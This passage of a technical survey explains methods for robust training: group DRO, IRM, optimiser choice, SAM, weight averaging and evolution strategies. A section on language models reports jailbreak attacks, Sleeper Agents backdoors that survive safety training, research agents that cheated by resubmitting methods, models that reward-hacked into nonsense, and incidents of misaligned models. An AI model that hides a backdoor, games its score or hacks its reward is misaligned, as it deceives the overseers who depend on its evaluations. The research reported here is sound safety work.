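Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) implemented this by giving each group a weight q_g. At each step, they multiplied each group's weight by exp(αL_g), where α is a small constant, rescaled the weights to sum to 1, and then took a gradient step on the weighted sum of the losses. In the opening example, suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5, α is 1, and we use model A's error rates as the losses. If the errors stayed at 2% and 40%, the rare group's weight would be 0.59 after one step and 0.98 after ten. Training would then focus on the rare cases until their error fell.

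Group DRO does not work by itself when the network can fit all its training data. Every solution that fits the data has near-zero loss on every group, so neither the average loss nor the worst-group loss distinguishes between these solutions. A new objective can only correct the solution if the network cannot satisfy both the old and new objectives at once. On the CelebA hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group test accuracy of about 41% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they added a strong penalty on the weights, which kept the network from fitting every example, group DRO reached about 87% and ordinary training did slightly worse than before.

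Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used such labels in a simpler method, discarding examples until all groups were the same size and then training as usual, and found it competitive with group DRO.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Group DRO protects against changes in how common the known groups are. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is more ambitious, because it aims to handle environments that do not appear in the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it for data from several environments, such as hospitals, on the assumption that a causal feature keeps the same relationship to the label everywhere while a spurious one does not. The practical version minimises

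Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ (dLₑ(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ]

Here Lₑ is the loss in environment e, f is the network's output, s is a number that rescales it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if rescaling the output slightly would not improve the fit in that environment. The penalty therefore favours networks whose confidence is right in every environment.

In the coloured digits described earlier, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. With cross-entropy loss, the best score for a network that uses only colour is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single score is best in both, so the penalty for such a network cannot be zero. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so the best score from shape alone is 1.10 in each. In the test environment, where colour usually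 points to the wrong label, Arjovsky and colleagues reported about 67% accuracy for IRM and 17% for ordinary training.

The success has been hard to repeat on realistic data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared 14 methods on seven image datasets, using the same networks and tuning effort for each. No method, including IRM, beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) gave a theoretical reason by showing that, even in a linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features.

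Choosing the settings is also difficult, because a developer who compared networks on held-out digits from the two training environments would prefer one that relies on colour, which is right 85% of the time there, to one that relies on shape, which is right 75% of the time. Robey reports that newer methods achieve leading results on unfamiliar medical images and molecules. Some of these methods learn how images vary between environments and apply those variations during training.

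### More varied data

New examples can rule out unwanted solutions that the objective alone cannot. In the cow example, adding one picture of a cow on a beach (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −10, target 1) leaves (1, 0) as the only setting with zero loss, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate will reach it from any starting point. Training takes longer, though, because the outline is the weaker signal. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the loss averaged over the two pictures, w₁ needs about 2,300 steps to come within 0.01 of its target. The CoinRun agents also needed only a few new examples, in their case levels with the coin elsewhere.

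Adding missing examples to the training data requires somebody to know which ones are missing. Data augmentation creates new examples automatically, and it helps most when its distortions resemble those that occur in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often did not carry over to new collections of real photographs. Most robustness methods did not help with those photographs. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception, but it closed only part of the gap in accuracy.

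Pretraining on data from the web increases robustness much further. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images with captions. It matched the 76.2% accuracy of an ordinary network trained on ImageNet when both were tested on that dataset. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ordinary network 25.2%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced most of this robustness to the diversity of the training images and found that learning from captions contributed little.

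The web contains many sketches, so part of the improvement may come from having seen sketches in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by training CLIP models on a large web collection from which they had removed drawings and other renditions. The models did much worse on renditions, which indicates that examples of the same style explained a large part of the original performance. A larger dataset improves robustness to a distribution shift mainly when it contains examples similar to the shifted data.

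### Adversarial training of language models

Chatbot developers use the same approach when they collect prompts that cause harmful answers and train the model to refuse them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model against an automated attack that appends strings of characters to a request. That attack then rarely worked, but attacks that rephrase the request in ordinary language still often succeeded.

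Training against known failures can also hide the ones that remain. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that caused the same misbehaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. This taught the models to recognise the phrase more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the other prompts but still misbehaved when the phrase appeared.

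*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes models to correct one specific safety failure at a time. The agent reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), political bias, and compliance with harmful requests nested inside other tasks.

### Automated searches for better post-training

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used AI agents to search for training methods. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score.

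The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a low share on any one benchmark pulls the score down sharply. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single share of zero makes the score zero. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data.

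According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then tested them in three ways:

- On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the highest-scoring method improved on the original model for all ten failures.
- In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, run with a tool called Petri, the selected methods helped in almost every case.
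- The methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Using varied benchmarks mattered because methods optimised on only one did not generalise. About three quarters of the methods built their training examples from the model's own outputs, so the model could often already produce the wanted behaviour. In one run, restricting the objective made more difference than restricting the data.

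The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

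In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model's full training. But the search optimized for that audit, so the result may not carry over to other tests.

The revised paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It does not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The method also requires an existing benchmark for the failure, and some failures are too new or too rare to have one.

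In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It found no single cause, though it thinks updated training environments have reduced biased reasoning in its newer models. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without leaving the permitted scope.

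## Changing the search: optimisers, flatness-seeking training, averaging and gradient-free methods

Developers can also change how training searches the weights without changing the loss or the data. This may help if training got stuck, or if it found a fragile solution when others fit equally well, but it is unlikely to help if the fragile solution has a lower loss than robust ones.

### Optimisers as a choice of solution

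Pascanu and colleagues argue that the choice of optimiser, which engineers usually base on speed, also affects what kind of solution training finds, much as the network's architecture does. If a loss is convex and has one minimum, every optimiser that converges reaches it, so only speed differs. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers take different paths to them. A given optimiser may even be unable to reach some solutions that the network could represent. The choice matters especially for large pretrained models, because developers who fine-tune one can change the optimiser but not the architecture.

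In one example, Pascanu and colleagues tested how the choice of optimiser affects forgetting. Gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, so if two weights can each correct the same error, both change and the output overshoots. Shampoo, an optimiser that estimates how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, should avoid some of these unnecessary changes. The researchers trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With Shampoo, the network forgot less of the earlier versions than with SGD or AdamW, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. The researchers tuned each optimiser separately and stopped each task according to test error, but they did not match training loss across optimisers. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

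### The margin each optimiser favours

With gradient descent, the weights of a homogeneous classifier tend towards a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, which asks for the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved similar results for two other optimisers. The constraints stay the same, but the measure of the weights' size changes:

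- Gradient descent favours a small Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. It favours a small max-norm, which is the size of the largest single weight.
- Muon treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so the step is equally strong in every direction that the gradient contains. It favours a small spectral norm in whichever layer has the largest one. A matrix's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen an input vector.

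Two matrices of 100 rows and 100 columns show how these preferences can differ.

| Matrix | Euclidean norm | Max-norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every position | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If both matrices gave the same margins, the Euclidean norm would not distinguish between them. The max-norm would favour the first, which responds only to the sum of its inputs, while the spectral norm would favour the second, which passes on all 100 inputs separately.

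The theorems assume that the learning rate shrinks over time, that the direction of the weights converges, and that the network is smooth. Smoothness excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows higher powers of ReLU. The proof for Adam also omits a tiny constant that practical versions add to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier proof that kept the constant gave the Euclidean margin, because if training never ends, the gradients shrink until the constant dominates. Real runs end long before that, so the proof without it is probably the better guide.

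In the cow example, gradient descent from zero produced a model that gets 99% of its output from the grass and 1% from the outline. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves both weights by the same amount at each step. If the steps shrink over time, it ends at (1/11, 1/11), and the outline's share rises to 9%. The model still fails on the beach, with an output of −0.82, and its robust radius falls from 10.05 to 7.8. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that for linear regression on a single example, sign descent finds the solution with the smallest max-norm and Muon finds the one with the smallest spectral norm. The cow model has only one output, so its spectral and Euclidean norms are equal and Muon would end at the same solution as gradient descent.

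Changing the optimiser therefore changes which solution training selects among those that fit equally well. None of these norms contains information about which feature will still predict the label in other settings.

### SGD and Adam on misleading features

Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD with Adam on six datasets that contain a misleading feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the first five and ordinary test accuracy for the last, with the spread between runs.

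| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |
| Digits joined to photographs | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Boolean features | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The researchers also tried several settings for Adam on these two datasets but took SGD's settings from an earlier study.

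The gaps on the two language datasets are much larger, but they may partly reflect a failure of search. The researchers tried only one learning rate for SGD on these datasets, and its average accuracy on CivilComments was 11 points lower, which suggests it had not learned the task as well. MultiNLI is better evidence for a difference in selection, because average accuracy differs by only 1.6 points while worst-group accuracy differs by almost 13.

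The Boolean dataset allows a fairer comparison. In it, a simple feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and a complicated rule always agrees. Vasudeva and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each optimiser and compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both had reached. Adam led SGD by 8.3 points with one way of drawing the starting weights but only 1.7 with another. They also matched the training loss in a task with MNIST digits, where zeros had a red patch in the corner and ones and twos had a green patch. After they swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.

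The explanation uses points in three clusters, with one negative cluster on the left and two positive ones on the right, one above the middle and one below. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well. Gradient descent aligns every neuron with the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. Sign descent takes equally large steps along both axes, so some neurons end up pointing diagonally and the boundary bends around the negative cluster. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss. In simulations with the usual loss, the bend raised ordinary test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

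Adam reduces the bias towards simple features but doesn't remove it. When the digit in the joined images agreed with the label 99% of the time, instead of 95% as in the table, worst-group accuracy was close to zero with both optimisers. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this accuracy to 71% for the Adam network and 60% for the SGD network. The Adam network had learned more about the photographs than the SGD network, but hardly used it before the last layer was retrained.

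### Muon on corrupted inputs and new tasks

Several developers of large language models now pretrain with Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Muon leads to better solutions. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and measured accuracy on images with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions. To test transfer, they froze each network and trained a new last layer for another task. They also trained small language models and measured perplexity on text with typing errors. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

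| Network and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images (accuracy) | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, corrupted images (accuracy) | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| ViT-S, transfer to recognising car models (accuracy) | 40.4% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2, text with typing errors (perplexity) | not tested | 39.7 | 37.9 |

Muon's lead over the next-best optimiser is small, particularly on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, where SGD did slightly better than Muon with blur and digital distortions. On ViT-S, a vision transformer, the next-best optimiser was Adam. All the optimisers were tuned equally, with the same number of epochs and the same kind of search over learning rates, and the results are averages over three seeds.

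The optimisers were not compared at equal training loss. Ruan and colleagues note that Muon trains nearly twice as fast as the others, so it may have got further in training after the same number of epochs. A network that is more accurate on clean images usually does better on corrupted ones too, so the gains may not be specific to robustness. The corruptions are also random, and the experiments don't include an adversary.

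Their theory does compare the optimisers at equal training loss. It assumes that classes fall into groups, such as the breeds of dog, and that each input has one component shared by its group and another specific to its class. If each group has n classes and the two components are equally strong, the trained classifier separates groups more strongly than it separates classes within a group, by a factor of 1 + n with Adam and √(1 + n) with Muon. For 100 classes per group, these factors are 101 and about 10. At a given loss, a smaller factor means a larger average margin, so Muon's margin is larger than Adam's. Muon's margin is also larger than gradient descent's until the loss becomes extremely small. The margin here is a difference between class scores, not a robust radius.

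Ruan and colleagues link Muon's better transfer to richer internal representations. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a layer's representations use, and found an average of 6.9 in the Muon-trained ViT-S and 1.9 in the Adam-trained one. Pascanu and colleagues, however, had attributed Shampoo's resistance to forgetting to a low effective rank. Yet Gronich and Vardi point out that Shampoo, if it keeps no record of past gradients, takes the same steps as Muon without momentum. Effective rank alone therefore seems unlikely to show which solution is better.

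The optimiser used in pretraining can also affect how well a model tolerates a particular kind of further training, even among models with similar scores. Qu and colleagues pretrained two language models with 561 million weights each, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model with both optimisers, searching over learning rates every time. Perplexity was 1% to 3% lower when the optimiser matched the one used in pretraining. Llama 2-7B, which its developers pretrained with Adam, reached 61.7% on a mathematics test after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, which restricts how far the weights can change, both optimisers reached about 59.6%.

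### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it as an approximate solution to

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

This resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary changes the weights instead of the inputs. Each update has two steps. SAM first climbs a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

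ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes the gradient at the raised point and applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

The second gradient roughly doubles the cost of training.

The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² shows how this leads to flatter solutions. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of η = 0.001 can settle at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 200. SAM keeps moving because the gradient at the raised point is not zero. Near the valley floor, each step multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 4ηρ², so the two weights slowly become closer in size. With ρ = 0.1, the sharpness falls to 20 after a little over 50,000 steps, but the network's response to every input stays the same.

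In larger networks, SAM often improves accuracy. Foret and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet and got an error rate of 21.4% after 200 epochs with SAM, compared with 22.3% after 400 epochs of ordinary training, which took about the same amount of computation. However, SAM had an extra setting to tune, ρ. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) found larger gains for a vision transformer trained without heavy augmentation. Its accuracy rose by 5.3 points on ordinary ImageNet images and almost 10 on corrupted ones.

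*On the Duality between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that SAM also makes networks harder to fool with small adversarial changes, without lowering their accuracy on unaltered images. The effect is much weaker than that of adversarial training. None of these comparisons held training loss equal, so the benefits could come from finding a better solution among those with the same training loss, or from fitting the training data less closely.

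### Whether flatness explains the gains

SAM may work for reasons other than flatness. In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, it usually ended at sharper minima than plain training did. Andriushchenko (2024) concludes in *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning* that sharpness is not a good indicator of performance on new data.

In a 2022 study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM helped most when ε was computed separately for each small group of examples, and that the benefit shrank as the groups grew. If SAM worked because it flattened the training loss, we would expect an ε computed from all the training data to work best.

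Mueller, Vlaar and colleagues (2023) applied SAM's climbing step only to the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network and typically hold about 0.1% of all weights. This could work better than applying it to every weight, even though it did not make the solutions flatter. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and found cases where some of the flattest solutions did badly on new data but SAM still reached good ones. In other cases, flatness-seeking methods reached flat solutions that did badly.

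When some training labels are wrong, SAM can improve accuracy by tens of points. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out that the network's accuracy peaks early in training, long before the loss converges. The flatness of the final minimum therefore can't explain the improvement.

Jacob Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) propose that SAM weakens the influence of features the network has already learned well, which helps it learn others. They found that SAM learned better features on Waterbirds, CelebA and joined images. This would counter gradient starvation, so SAM would change which solution training selects, but through the features it learns and not through flatness. SAM would not help in the cow example, where the features are fixed. Both of its steps there run along the direction (1, 10), so a run from zero ends near the same solution as gradient descent.

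### Averaging weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes the mean of the weights at several points late in a training run:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)/K

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) kept the learning rate fairly high during this phase, so the weights kept moving around a low-loss region instead of settling. Their average lies nearer the middle of that region. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100, averaging raised test accuracy from 72.6% to 73.9% with the same number of epochs. The averaged weights had a slightly higher training loss than those from ordinary training, so SWA's gain in accuracy did not come from minimising the training loss more effectively.

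Averaging works only if the loss is low between the solutions. The two-weight network returns its input unchanged at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but their average is the saddle point (0, 0), where the output is always zero. Averaging networks trained from different seeds usually fails for the same reason, but it often works for runs that share their early training. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tend to lie in a connected low-loss region. Pascanu and colleagues mention that averaging can work even when the copies were fine-tuned for different rewards.

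Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used this in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned a CLIP model 72 times with different settings, as a developer might to find the best one. They then built a "greedy soup" by adding models to the average one at a time, in order of validation accuracy, and keeping each only if it did not lower the average's accuracy. The table compares the soup with the best single model and with an ensemble, which averages the models' predictions instead of their weights. The last column gives the average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet.

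| Method | ImageNet | Shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

All three draw on the same 72 runs, so tuning effort was equal. The soup takes no more compute to run than a single model, while an ensemble has to run every member. The comparison did not control for training loss, and the fine-tuning runs differed in augmentation and length, so the soup averages over more than the random seed.

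In a related paper, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which improved accuracy on shifted images by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods. Fine-tuning had overwritten some of the robustness that came from varied pretraining data, and averaging recovered part of it. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) adapted SWA to data from unfamiliar environments and reported an average gain of 1.6 points on five image datasets. The gain is small, but few methods had beaten well-tuned ordinary training on such datasets by even one point.

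### Averaging predictions

An ensemble doesn't need connected solutions, because each network computes its own answer before the ensemble combines them. The ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. If three networks each err on 20% of inputs, independently of one another, a majority vote errs on 10.4%, compared with 20% if all three make the same mistakes.

Ensembles therefore reduce the part of the error that varies between runs, which partly remedies underspecification. They do little about errors that every run shares. None of the 100 BERT copies answered more than 4% of the passive-sentence questions correctly, so a majority vote among them could not have done well either. An ensemble of the CoinRun agents would likewise have run past the coin.

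Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating a network's uncertainty and found that ensembles generally gave the most reliable confidence estimates under distribution shift. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensembles are mostly no more robust than their better ordinary accuracy would predict, and that a larger single network could match their gains. Ensembles protect even less against adversarial attacks, because changes that fool one network often fool others, and an attacker who knows the members can target all of them at once.

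### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) search without computing gradients. For a network with weights w, each round works as follows:

1. Draw N vectors of random noise, ε₁ to ε_N, each as long as the list of weights.
2. Run a copy of the network with weights w + σεᵢ for each vector, where σ is a small number, and record its reward.
3. Subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation to get a score Rᵢ for each copy.
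4. Move the weights towards the noise that scored well: w ← w + (α/N) Σ Rᵢεᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.

On average, this follows the gradient of the reward averaged over a cloud of nearby weights. If we write the objective as a loss, that average is approximately

L(w) + (σ²/2) × (trace of the Hessian)

so ES has a mild preference for flat regions. Its main appeal for language models lies in the search itself. Standard reinforcement learning varies the choice of each token and then has to work out which of many choices earned the reward. ES varies the weights once for a whole answer and needs only the final reward.

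Researchers long assumed that evolution strategies (ES) could not work with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, with only 30 noisy copies per round. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, ES earned more reward than two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The team used the same ES settings for every model but tuned PPO and GRPO for each model separately, which gave those two methods an advantage. The higher reward suggests that ES searched more successfully, not that it chose differently among equally good solutions.

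Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES gives more consistent results from run to run and is less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in an unintended way. They tested this by rewarding models for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce very short nonsense unless a penalty kept them close to the original model, whereas models trained with ES kept giving sensible answers without the penalty. They suggest that a hack is harder to find when it has to work across many nearby sets of weights. This is plausible for hacks that depend on precise weights, but the test used one simple reward and few repeated runs. If nonsense earns the most reward, the objective is at fault, and a method that avoids the nonsense may be searching less thoroughly. A stronger test would compare how often models hack at equal reward.

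Later work supports the claim that ES can train large models, but not that it generally does better than reinforcement learning. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made ES much faster by using low-rank noise and found it competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that ES came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning with a similar amount of computation. However, the ES-trained models lost much more of their earlier abilities, and their weights moved much further.

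This may be because nearly all of each ES step is random movement. With N noisy copies and n weights, the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient is about √(N/n), or one ten-thousandth for 30 copies and three billion weights. Pretrained models tolerate random changes to their weights well, which is probably why ES works at all. But the random movement accumulates over hundreds of steps, and the new task's reward doesn't protect abilities it doesn't measure.
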